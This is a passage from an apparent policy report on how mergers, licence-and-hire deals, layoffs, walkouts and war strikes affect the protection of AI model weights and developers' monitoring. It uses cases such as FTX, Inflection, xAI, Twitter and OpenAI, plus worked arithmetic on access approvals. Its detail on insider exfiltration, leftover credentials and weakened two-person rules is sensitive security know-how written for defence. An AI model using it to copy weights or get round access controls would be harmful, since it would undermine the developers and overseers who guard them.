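The evidence on financial distress is different. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, studied 188 successful attacks on 144 listed US companies between 2005 and 2014. The victims tended to be large, well known and highly valued, with relatively little debt. Hardly any had trouble raising money, and in the part of the sample with data on board committees, companies that had such trouble were less likely to suffer an attack. However, companies whose shares had recently done badly were more likely to be victims, which fits the idea that trouble attracts attackers.

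Clement also compares deals for struggling hospitals with other deals. A hospital counts as struggling if its description in the merger database mentioned bankruptcy or its operating earnings were negative in the year before the merger. The breach rate was 5.6% in deals for struggling hospitals, against 2.1% in the comparison group, and 6.4% in other deals, against 3.0%. After adjustment, the estimated increase was 3.5 percentage points for struggling hospitals and 4.6 for the others, a difference well within the margin of error. These figures therefore give no evidence that a merger puts struggling hospitals in more danger than healthy ones. Clement suggests that struggling hospitals may appeal less to attackers, or that some had already closed.

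But these records contain only breaches that somebody noticed and disclosed, and a company that has dismissed its security team notices fewer. If, for example, 3 in every 100 healthy companies suffer a break-in each year and 80% of those notice, the records would show 2.4 break-ins per 100. If 5 in every 100 struggling companies suffer one but only 40% of those notice, the records would show 2.0, and the struggling companies would look safer despite having more break-ins. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but the case of FTX, which learned of its own theft from an adviser, shows that they can be low.

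Kamiya and colleagues' sample also covers only companies with stock market data, and only attacks that exposed personal information. Companies usually lose their stock exchange listing when they file for bankruptcy, so the study provides little evidence about what happens after a filing. The sample would exclude an intrusion like Nortel's, which was aimed at research and business plans.

### Does turmoil cause the breaches?

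Bad management can cause both a breach and a collapse, and FTX is an extreme case. Ray told Congress that he had never seen "such an utter failure of corporate controls", referring to its accounts as much as its computers. Its executives would have been careless with keys even in a profitable year. Clement's method deals with much of this problem because both groups consist of hospitals that merged at some point, so lasting differences between well-run and badly run hospitals should largely cancel out. But it still assumes that merger timing is close to random, which Clement could not test directly.

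Sometimes the breach comes first and helps to cause the turmoil, as at 23andMe. In November 2024 the US subsidiaries of Stoli, a vodka maker, filed for bankruptcy after ransomware disabled their accounting system and left them unable to give lenders up-to-date figures, according to MSSP Alert's *The Cyber-Driven Domino Effect*. Kamiya and colleagues found that the probability of bankruptcy rose after an attack. *Data breaches and firm credit risk* reports more financial distress and a higher chance of another breach after a first one. Counting breaches at bankrupt companies without checking the dates would therefore wrongly attribute many earlier breaches to bankruptcy.

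Differences in disclosure also distort the comparison. The public knows how FTX stored its keys because its new managers had to account for the losses in court. A solvent private company might not have disclosed this. A former employee made the Nortel intrusion public three years after the bankruptcy. The best-known cases are also a poor sample, because people remember them for their enormous losses. Thousands of US companies file for bankruptcy every year, and most never appear in the news for a break-in.

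Overall, the case that mergers increase hacking is fairly strong. The relative increase is large, but it amounts to around three or four extra breaches per hundred hospitals, and about 94% of hospitals in the merger window reported none. The figures show no sign that a shortage of money by itself attracts attackers, though poor detection could be hiding an effect. No study like Clement's appears to cover the days around a bankruptcy filing. The evidence for that period comes mostly from FTX, where the timing is hard to attribute to chance.

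### What carries over to model weights

Like a stolen crypto key, a stolen weights file gives the thief its full value at once, and the owner can't cancel it. A stolen password is less serious if the company finds out in time to change it.

Theft of model weights is harder to contain and detect than theft of crypto-assets. FTX's staff could protect the remaining coins by moving them before the thief did, because a transfer empties the old wallet. But moving weights to a safer machine doesn't remove a copy that a thief already has. Crypto transfers also appear on a public ledger, which is how outsiders saw the FTX theft as it happened. Copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, and only the developer's own logs would show the transfer.

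Emergency copies of weights are also a problem. Ramanathan's device no longer controlled FTX's assets once the company had moved them on to BitGo, but an engineer who saved weights to a personal drive during a crisis would still have them afterwards unless someone remembered to wipe the drive.

Model weights are much larger than a crypto key, which is short enough to write on paper, and their size can make them slower to steal. Over a fast link, a thief could still copy a one-terabyte model twice in the half hour that BitGo needed to prepare its wallets, but a strict cap on outgoing traffic would make a single copy take days. That would give new managers time to find out who has access, as long as somebody keeps the cap in place and watches the traffic.

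Attackers who want a ransom have good reason to avoid companies that can't pay, but a developer's insolvency wouldn't deter someone who wants to steal its model. The low rate of recorded attacks on companies short of money is therefore no reassurance that weights are safe. AI developers also resemble the companies that are hacked repeatedly. UCCS's *How data breaches inform company methods and policies* describes a review of 1,014 breaches at US companies between 2021 and 2024, which found that repeat victims tended to be large and to spend heavily on research, which often means they have trade secrets worth stealing.

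The hospital percentages can't be applied to AI developers, which are few and face different attackers. The timing may apply better, because news of a deal reaches spies as well as ordinary criminals, and merging two companies' systems means reassigning keys whatever those systems store. In Clement's data, the rise in hacking began well before the deals were signed. A developer that waits until a sale or a bankruptcy filing to tighten control of its weights may be too late, as FTX was when it had to arrange safe storage during a theft.

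## What changes when a developer is acquired or its staff are hired away?

A solvent developer can also be sold, usually without a judge reviewing the terms. In a *share purchase*, the buyer acquires the company. In an *asset purchase*, it buys selected property, such as the weights, but not the company. In a *licence-and-hire deal*, a larger company hires the developer's key staff and licenses its technology, while the developer stays independent and keeps its weights.

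| | Share purchase | Asset purchase | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the weights afterwards | The same company, under a new owner | The buyer, if the contract lists them | The original company |
| Where the copies are | Where they were, at first | With the buyer, and with the seller until it deletes its own | With the original company, and perhaps the licensee |
| Security staff | Still employed, at first | Only those the buyer hires | Only those the licensee doesn't hire |
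| Contracts and legal duties | Continue | Pass to the buyer only if it accepts them or the law imposes them | Stay with the original company |

If a developer has promised a customer that it will report any security breach within three days, the promise still holds after a share purchase, because the company that made it still exists. But the new owner can replace the board, cut the security budget and order staff to open up access to the weights.

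In an asset purchase, the buyer could acquire the weights without taking on that customer's contract. Courts usually don't hold a buyer to the seller's obligations, but they sometimes do, for instance when the buyer is really the old company under a new name.

After a licence-and-hire deal, the original developer still has its model weights and the commitments it made, but it may have lost the staff who knew how to secure the weights and meet those commitments.

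### Inflection and Microsoft

Inflection AI, founded in 2022, made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The fullest public account is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority.

Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. Inflection still owned its models and could license them to others. The licence covered everything relevant to developing the models and chatbots. The CMA removed the itemised list from its published decision, so it is not publicly clear whether Microsoft received the weights.

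Inflection appointed a new chief executive on the day of the announcement and announced the rest of its new management team two months later. Pi stayed online throughout. Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection some of the people it had just hired from the company to help keep its operations running. Inflection owned its weights but relied partly on a competitor's employees for technical support. Some of these engineers may have needed to keep their old Inflection accounts.

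Microsoft argued that it had merely hired individuals, and that the licence protected them from being sued for using what they knew. The CMA disagreed, finding that merger law applied because a team and its know-how can count as a business even without other assets. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. A competition authority can therefore review a deal in which no company is sold, but it judges the deal by its effect on competition, so it can clear the deal even if the remaining company protects its weights poorly.

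Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept in 2024, hiring its chief executive and key employees and licensing its AI systems and datasets. Three US senators called for an investigation into the practice, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*.

### Character.AI and Google

In August 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and some of its researchers. Google also took a non-exclusive licence to the company's then-current language models, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026) puts the price at $2.7 billion.

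Character.AI kept far more of its staff than Inflection did. Google hired about 20% of Character.AI's employees, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*. The company's general counsel became interim chief executive. MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing Deal* reports that the company was advertising for a head of content policy and a security engineer for privacy when its founders left. Those adverts may reflect growth rather than departures, but they show that a service with about 20 million monthly users, mostly aged 13 to 25, still had important safety and security jobs to fill.

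The company later switched to open models because, its interim chief executive said, training frontier models had become "insanely expensive". A developer that switches has less reason to keep employing experts on its older models, but the weights of those models remain sensitive for as long as it stores them.

Siegler argues that Google gutted Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy two years later, but accepts that the company's safety problems began before the deal. Shazeer has since left Google for OpenAI, taking his know-how to a third company. Disney's recent hiring from Character.AI suggests that buyers may value people much more than technology. Disney budgeted $180 million for the staff (Lang, 2026, *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI*), nine times the $20 million it bid for a licence and some legal claims.

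### xAI's safety framework under SpaceX

In February 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, announced that it was acquiring xAI, his AI company (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). It was the largest acquisition on record, according to KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*. SpaceX also took on xAI's legal troubles. It had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could come from complaints about sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot, Grok (*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*).

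xAI had published a safety framework just before the deal and replaced it in June 2026. The table compares the December version, by xAI (2025), with the later one, by xAI (2026).

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on dangerous answers | Models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | No number |
| Limit on dishonesty | Models lie in fewer than half the cases on a named test | No number |
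| Staff who report breaches of the framework | May do so anonymously, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation" is one way to identify incidents |
| Checks on whether xAI follows it | Periodic audits by staff responsible for each risk | Continuing legal and compliance reviews |
| Attackers the security measures should stop | A "motivated non-state actor" | Also insiders and state-sponsored groups, under a goal reviewed at least yearly |

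xAI's written plans for protecting its model weights became more ambitious, but its commitments about model behaviour became harder to check. Without numbers in those commitments, an outsider can't easily tell whether xAI has broken them.

The takeover may not explain these changes. The new version borrows much of its language from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which suggests that xAI rewrote it partly for European regulators. Musk also led both companies, so the deal is a weak test of what a new owner might do. xAI was also slow to keep its promises before the deal. Its first draft, from February 2025, promised an update within three months (xAI, 2025), but the next version is dated six months after the draft (xAI, 2025).

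The June framework doesn't mention SpaceX or identify who supervises xAI's security team. A parent company may bring money and experienced staff, but it may also let an executive with a product deadline overrule a security chief who refuses to share the weights. A security chief who can go directly to the board is better able to resist, and a buyer could make that access part of the company's rules.

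Before SpaceX sold shares to the public, several safety groups signed a letter about xAI's record. WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who co-founded one of the groups, called xAI's safety practices the worst among frontier developers "nearly across the board". A stock market listing gives such critics a new audience, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about serious risks.

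### Why a promise doesn't bind the buyer

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and Inflection, made safety commitments to governments, and each agreed to publish a safety framework. Inflection had lost almost all its staff two months earlier, and it isn't among the twelve companies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed in December 2025 as having published policies. Several larger signatories are also missing from the list, so the loss of staff may not be the reason. The commitments weren't a contract, so no government could sue Inflection for breach of contract.

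Unlike a contract, which a particular party has the right to enforce, a voluntary commitment usually gives nobody that right. After a share purchase, the commitment remains the company's policy until the new board changes it, but after an asset purchase, the buyer has made no such commitment.

As in a bankruptcy sale, the purchase agreement can make the commitment legally binding, but the parties need to choose who can enforce it. If only the seller can, it may have little reason to sue once paid. A better agreement would give a government body, a major customer or an independent trustee the right to sue. It would also require the buyer to obtain the same promise from anyone who later buys the weights.

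Legislation can bind a new owner without its agreement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but a new owner can still have the company rewrite the framework, as xAI did in June 2026.

### The weeks around closing

Before a deal, bidders examine the seller's documents in a *data room*, usually a secure website. Contracts, security audits and test results belong there, but the weights don't. If bidders test the model under supervision, the seller can log every request.

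Until the deal closes, the seller should remain in charge, and competition law generally forbids the buyer from running the business early. Legal authority passes to the buyer immediately at closing, but combining the two companies' computer systems may take months. During those months, staff can easily assume that someone at the other company is watching an alert.

The riskiest technical step is often connecting the two companies' *identity systems*, which record who works at each company and what they can access. Once these are connected, an account at one company may be able to open files at the other. Each company also has administrators who can give people access. Suppose the seller has 12 administrators and requires any two of them to approve a copy of the weights, which allows 66 possible pairs. If the buyer's 40 administrators get the same powers, there are 52 administrators and 1,326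 possible pairs, about twenty times as many. An attacker or a dishonest employee then has far more ways to get around the same rule.

A safer method is to keep the weights in a separate system with its own short list of administrators, and to connect everything else first. Before connecting anything, the buyer should also search the seller's old logs for intruders, since Marriott unknowingly inherited intruders when it bought Starwood.

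In many asset purchases, the seller temporarily keeps running the systems under a *transition services agreement*. The buyer then owns the weights, but the seller's staff control access to them and monitor the logs. Those staff may be looking for new jobs, and their employer has little left at stake. The agreement therefore needs to specify who responds to an alert at night, how quickly the seller must close an account when the buyer asks, and when the seller must delete its last copy. The same questions arose in the Inflection deal, although the roles were reversed and the company that had hired the staff helped the company that still owned the weights.

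### What can the US stop a foreign buyer from doing?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It covers deals that give a foreign buyer control of a US business, and some smaller stakes in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) explains. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, suspend it, or recommend that the President block or unwind it, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

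The power to impose conditions may be the most useful of these for protecting weights. CFIUS could require that the weights stay in the United States and that only approved staff have access to them. Those terms would bind the buyer, unlike the seller's safety policy. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) note that CFIUS can monitor such restrictions for years and inspect a company's premises.

A full notice to CFIUS starts a 45-day review, and a further 45-day investigation has become common. Together they last longer than the 80 days that Character.AI planned between its bankruptcy filing and the closing of its sale. A government shutdown from February to April 2026 left a substantial backlog, according to Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

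CFIUS reviews foreign investments in businesses. It could clearly review a foreign company's purchase of a US developer's shares, but it might not be able to review the purchase of a weights file alone, because its rules exclude assets that don't amount to a business. A foreign licence-and-hire deal is harder to classify. CFIUS could treat the departing team as a business, as the CMA did, but it's unclear whether it would.

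Export rules could fill this gap, because they apply to an item whoever owns it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. As of early December 2026, it remains unclear whether any other export rule specifically controls weights. Broader rules still restrict exports to sanctioned parties and for certain military uses, and could cover a weights file.

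Whether weights are export-controlled also affects CFIUS review. Most notifications are voluntary, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), they can be mandatory when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in a sensitive US business or when a deal involves critical technology subject to export controls. If weights aren't controlled, a private foreign buyer of a developer may not have to notify CFIUS, which would then have to discover the deal for itself.

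Forcing a foreign owner to sell a US company can take years. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, a US maker of video equipment used by the military, in 2020 without notifying the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The President ordered Suirui to sell it in July 2025, and the government sued to enforce the order in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Unsheathing its Sword* (2026). A similar order could force a foreign owner to sell an AI developer, but might not recover every copy of the weights made while it owned the company.

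## What happens to access and monitoring during mass layoffs or a walkout?

A developer that lays off half its staff still has its money, servers and legal authority. But former staff may still be able to log in, and the alarms and approval rules may keep running with too few people left to act on them. A walkout, in which staff resign together, brings the same two dangers, but the staff choose the date. If staff leave through a deal with a larger company, that company can at least lend them back, as Microsoft did with Inflection's former staff.

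### Former staff who can still log in

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh resigned from Cisco, the US networking company, in about April 2018. Five months later he accessed its systems on Amazon's cloud and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) behind its WebEx Teams meeting service. More than 16,000 accounts went down for up to two weeks. According to the US Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network*, Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded customers more than $1 million. The department doesn't explain how Ramesh still had access. No customer data was compromised. A former employee with similar access to an AI developer's cloud account might be able to copy or delete model weights.

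The gap lasted about an hour at Opexus, a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. In February 2025 Opexus discovered that an employee, Sohaib Akhter, had a felony conviction, and fired him and his twin brother Muneeb in an online meeting. The times below come from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), which doesn't name the company.

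| Time on 18 February 2025 | What happened, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|
| About 4:50 pm | The company fires both brothers and disables Sohaib's network connection and Windows account |
| 4:55 pm | Sohaib tries to log in and fails; Muneeb finds he is still connected |
| 4:56 pm | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database, then deletes it |
| 4:59 pm | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
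| By 5:52 pm | He has deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22–6:28 pm | He copies about 1,805 government files from his work laptop to a USB drive |

A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and other charges in May 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. Both brothers had pleaded guilty to hacking offences in 2015, before Opexus hired them.

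Opexus seems to have had the right procedure, since it cut off one brother's access as it fired him, but it failed to cut off the other's. By the prosecutors' timings, Muneeb deleted a database every 35 seconds on average for 56 minutes. In that time, someone with access to a one-terabyte model could copy it four times over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. A company can restore a deleted database from good backups, but it can't undo the copying of its weights.

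Mass layoffs make such a miss much more likely. Suppose 1,000 people leave on one day, each with 15 accounts, keys and other credentials. If the company closes 99.9% of them on time, 15 stay open. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists several that are easy to overlook when a company closes someone's main account:

- accounts on individual services that the central login system doesn't manage
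- *tokens*, stored credentials that let software log in without a password
- connections between one service and another
- public links to shared files.

Closing accounts too hastily is also risky. Engineers sometimes run automated jobs under their own names, and one of those jobs may send logs to the security team. If an administrator disables the account without checking, the logs stop arriving, and the security team may mistake the lack of alerts for a lack of incidents.

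### When departing staff copy data

People who resign know they are leaving before their employer does, and available figures suggest that some use that time to copy files. Cyberhaven, which sells software for detecting data leaks, analysed 372,000 unauthorised transfers among 1.4 million workers over six months. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that incidents rose 83% in the two weeks before an employee resigned and 38% between giving notice and the last day. The larger rise therefore came before the employer had reason to watch that person more closely. Source code made up 13.8% of the data.

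Dawn Cappelli reached a similar conclusion from criminal cases. She worked at CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. By 2011, CERT had collected more than 80 cases of insiders stealing intellectual property. Cappelli told Silicon UK that most of the insiders took the material within 30 days of resigning. They were typically technical staff who used their authorised access during office hours to take what they had been working on. She advised going back through 30 days of logs whenever somebody resigns.

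It's much less clear how many leavers take data. Cyberhaven found that 9.4% of employees did so during the six months. Redmond Channel Partner's *New Study Highlights Data Losses from Employee Turnover* (2009) reports a Ponemon Institute survey of 945 US adults, in which 59% of those who had left a firm took company data. The two figures may not conflict, because the survey counted only people who had changed jobs, while most of Cyberhaven's workers were presumably not leaving. Both figures come from the security industry (Symantec sponsored the survey), and the survey is old. The timing seems better supported than the totals, since Cyberhaven's monitoring and CERT's cases agree on it.

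These findings apply most directly to a walkout. In a layoff, the employer can close accounts before telling anyone, although rumours often circulate for weeks beforehand. US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Many keep staff on the payroll for that period but cut off their access at once. A developer that didn't would give them two months to copy files. *Are mass layoffs and data breaches connected?* (Binghamton University, 2026) proposes that laid-off workers increase the security risks for their former employers, but it does not measure this effect.

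Cappelli's advice is also hard to follow when many people leave at once. If 200 people resign on one day, somebody has to check 6,000 person-days of logs, and some of the people who know how to read them may have resigned too.

### xAI's claim against Xuechen Li

xAI's dispute with one of its first engineers gives an unusually exact timeline. Xuechen Li joined in February 2024, helped to train the company's Grok models and had access across all its technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. He had accepted a job at OpenAI, and he resigned from xAI on 28 July. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything.

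xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software meant to detect such transfers. That was 17 days after the alleged copying. It also says that Li had deleted logs and renamed files to hide what he did, and that he admitted this in writing with his lawyer present. According to xAI, he changed the password to the most important account on the day the company confronted him, and his lawyer later said that he couldn't remember the new one.

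Li denies wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that at a hearing in September 2025, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a restraining order but warned that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. Judge Rita Lin found enough evidence to grant the order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for examination, but allowed him to object on the ground of self-incrimination. It also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. The order was temporary and didn't decide whether Li was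 liable.

xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that two admitted keeping work chats on their own devices. Another tried to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI and failed, which suggests that xAI had closed at least that route. Judge Lin found nothing to show that OpenAI had encouraged any theft or used what was taken. She dismissed the case in February 2026 and again in June, this time without letting xAI amend its complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

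xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets, but press accounts of what Li allegedly took describe source code. For weights, a delay of 17 days would matter even more, because whoever had the file could have been running the model throughout. And xAI was a solvent company with a dedicated security team that was checking its logs. A developer that had just dismissed that team might not have noticed at all.

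### Twitter's duties after its staff left

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, when it had about 7,500 employees, and dismissed about half of them a week later. In mid-November he told the rest to commit to "extremely hardcore" work or leave, and many chose to leave. By April 2023 about 1,500 employees remained, according to Musk.

Twitter was under an FTC order at the time. In May 2022 it had agreed to pay $150 million to settle charges that it targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses people had given it for security. The order required it to run a privacy and security programme, assess the risks of new products before launch, and submit to regular outside assessments. Two weeks after Musk took over, the heads of information security, privacy and compliance resigned. A company lawyer then warned colleagues that engineers would have to certify their own compliance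 with the order.

With self-certification, the engineer who wants to launch a feature also decides whether it is safe. The company can still produce a signed form for every release, so an assessor who looks only at the paperwork may see no change. If a developer let staff certify their own access to its weights instead of requiring independent approval, its records could look just as complete.

In a September 2023 court filing, the Justice Department used former employees' testimony to the FTC to argue that the company had become chaotic and that the cuts had left nobody responsible for some privacy and security controls. The company, by then renamed X, accused the FTC of bias and asked the court to end the order, but the court refused.

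In February 2024 Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress that Musk had instructed staff in December 2022 to give several outside writers full access to Twitter's systems. She said long-serving security employees feared that this would breach the FTC's order, so they had staff look up material for the writers instead. The safeguard held because a few people who knew the rules were still there and were willing to get around Musk's instruction, but another round of cuts could easily have removed them. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over this incident or the layoffs.

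In March 2023 Twitter found parts of its source code on GitHub. It had them taken down and asked a court to make GitHub identify whoever had posted them. The code had apparently been public for several months, and executives reportedly suspected someone who had left in 2022. If they were right, the leak fits the research on departing staff, and the delay in finding it is consistent with having fewer people to monitor for leaks. But before the layoffs, Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, had alleged in a 2022 whistleblower complaint that about half the employees had access to sensitive internal systems. The layoffs may therefore have made an existing weakness worse.

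### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. The following Monday, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for his return, and the mass resignation never happened.

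If the signatories had left, OpenAI would still have owned its models, and its board would still have had full legal authority over them. But perhaps 70 employees would have remained, and not necessarily those who knew how to run the safety systems. Automated filters could have kept working for a while, but someone would have had to repair them, investigate what they flagged and decide which accounts to ban.

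Microsoft was the only outsider that could have stepped in quickly. Its licence covered OpenAI's technology, except any future system that OpenAI's board judged to have reached human-level general intelligence. OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft also sold access to them directly, with its own filters and reviewers. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said that week that Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

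For Microsoft's own customers, that was probably true of monitoring as well. But OpenAI held the accounts and logs of ChatGPT's users, and a licence to use a model doesn't normally include the right to read another company's logs or ban its customers. OpenAI's board, already in crisis, would have had to negotiate a contract within days giving that authority to Microsoft, which was hiring away OpenAI's staff. Engineers who moved to Microsoft could have resumed monitoring the same systems only if OpenAI let them keep their access.

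The licence also limited what the board could do. If the directors had switched off OpenAI's own service because they thought nobody was left to run the models safely, Microsoft could presumably have kept serving the models to its customers.

After the letter, OpenAI knew that almost anyone on its staff might soon leave, and the research suggests that copying increases when employees are about to leave. OpenAI could have blocked all transfers of weights until the dispute ended, but the engineers who could impose the block had probably signed the letter. No theft from those days has become public.

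### Cuts to AI safety teams

News reports of departures seldom identify a check that stopped, so it is hard to judge from them whether a developer's monitoring has suffered. The work that the departing staff did matters more than the name of their team. The superalignment team that OpenAI disbanded in May 2024 studied how to control future models much more capable than people. Losing it might make later models more dangerous, but it didn't interrupt the daily work of responding to alerts. If four engineers who do that work resign, monitoring suffers immediately, though the news may never report it.

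People also need to feel able to raise the alarm. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The allegation concerns one dismissal and doesn't show that xAI cut a team or stopped a particular check. If it is true, though, colleagues who saw him fired might keep their own concerns to themselves.

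### How checks weaken as a team shrinks

We can calculate some of the effects with simple arithmetic. Suppose 12 people at a developer both approve sensitive access to the weights and review security alerts. Each access request needs two approvals. Each person is available a quarter of the time, works an average of 36 hours a week after holidays, and can check 100 alerts a week. The systems produce 1,000 alerts a week.

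If *n* people keep unrelated hours, the chance that fewer than two are available at a given moment is 0.75ⁿ + *n* × 0.25 × 0.75ⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting that from 1 gives the first row of the table.

| | 12 people | 6 people | 3 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two approvers are available, without a rota | 84% | 47% | 16% |
| Best cover that a shift rota can give | Two on duty at all times | One on duty at all times | Nobody for 60 of the week's 168 hours |
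| Alerts unread after four weeks | None | 1,600 | 2,800 |
| Wait before anyone reads a new alert at that point | Under a week | 19 days | 65 days |

If the number of approvers falls from twelve to three, the number of possible pairs falls from 66 to three, so two dishonest employees are less likely to find each other. But most requests then have to wait. Managers under pressure may drop the two-person rule, or one approver may borrow a colleague's password to give both approvals. A developer can avoid part of the problem by requiring two people to release weights but only one to block access. An engineer working alone overnight can then still stop a transfer.

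Many companies have engineers on call at home instead of on shift. If a team shrinks from 12 people to three, each engineer goes from being on call one week in twelve to one week in three, on top of their normal work. Some of them will probably look for another job, and each resignation means the others are on call more often.

In this example, the team can shrink from 12 people to 10 and still read every alert, so a manager might reasonably conclude that it had been too big. With nine people, the backlog grows by 100 alerts a week until somebody hires more staff or reduces the number of alerts. The figures would probably be worse in a real layoff, because departing staff download files and administrators close accounts, and both set off extra alerts.

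Sorting alerts by urgency would help a lot, and AI tools can now do much of the initial review. The most suspicious transfers would then be reviewed sooner, though a careful thief would try to make a transfer look routine. Someone with authority also has to act on the alerts, unless the developer lets the software suspend accounts automatically. Automatic suspension seems well suited to protecting weights because it is fast and weights take minutes to copy. But a false alarm could lock out the last engineer who knows how to reverse the suspension.

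Before announcing layoffs, a developer can also reduce what the remaining staff have to watch by deleting spare copies of the weights, closing research access to them and blocking outgoing transfers. If it has split a key among several people, it should check that enough of them are staying for the key to remain usable.

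## What can war do to weights and oversight?

A developer that is about to lay off staff can make its weights safer by deleting spare copies. In a war, it could lose the model by doing this, because one missile can destroy the building that holds the last copy. In March 2026 drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and Amazon has since said that it can't recover some of the data in them.

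### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host US forces. Its targets included data centres run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS divides each region into at least three *availability zones*, which are isolated from each other but no more than 100 kilometres apart (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If one zone fails, the others should be able to take over.

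According to the incident log of Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2026), "objects" hit a data centre in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the generators. A second UAE zone lost power at about 10 am the next day. AWS described these outages in the log as a "localized power issue" and first mentioned drones about 36 hours after the first outage. Drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE, and another had landed close to a third site, in Bahrain.

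Amazon's forecasts grew steadily worse. The first two rows of the table come from the log. The April row draws on Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) and Mobile Europe's *Amazon says UAE, Bahrain data centres will take months to repair*. The last row draws on Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

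| Date | What had failed | Expected recovery | Advice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One UAE zone | Several hours | Use the other UAE zones or another region |
| 2 March | Two UAE zones, one site in Bahrain | At least a day | Restore from remote backups in another region, ideally in Europe |
| 30 April | UAE region can't reliably run customers' applications | Several months | Move whatever is still accessible; restore the rest from remote backups |
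| 15 September | One UAE zone and the whole Bahrain region | Never, for data held only there | Most customers had already moved |

For about 17 hours, the advice included moving to the other UAE zones. A developer that followed this advice and copied its weights from the first damaged zone to the second would have lost access to both copies the next morning.

Iran struck an AWS site in Bahrain again on 1 April, and the interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR (2026). Markovic reports that the loss of a second zone that month took the whole Bahrain region offline. In September, Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

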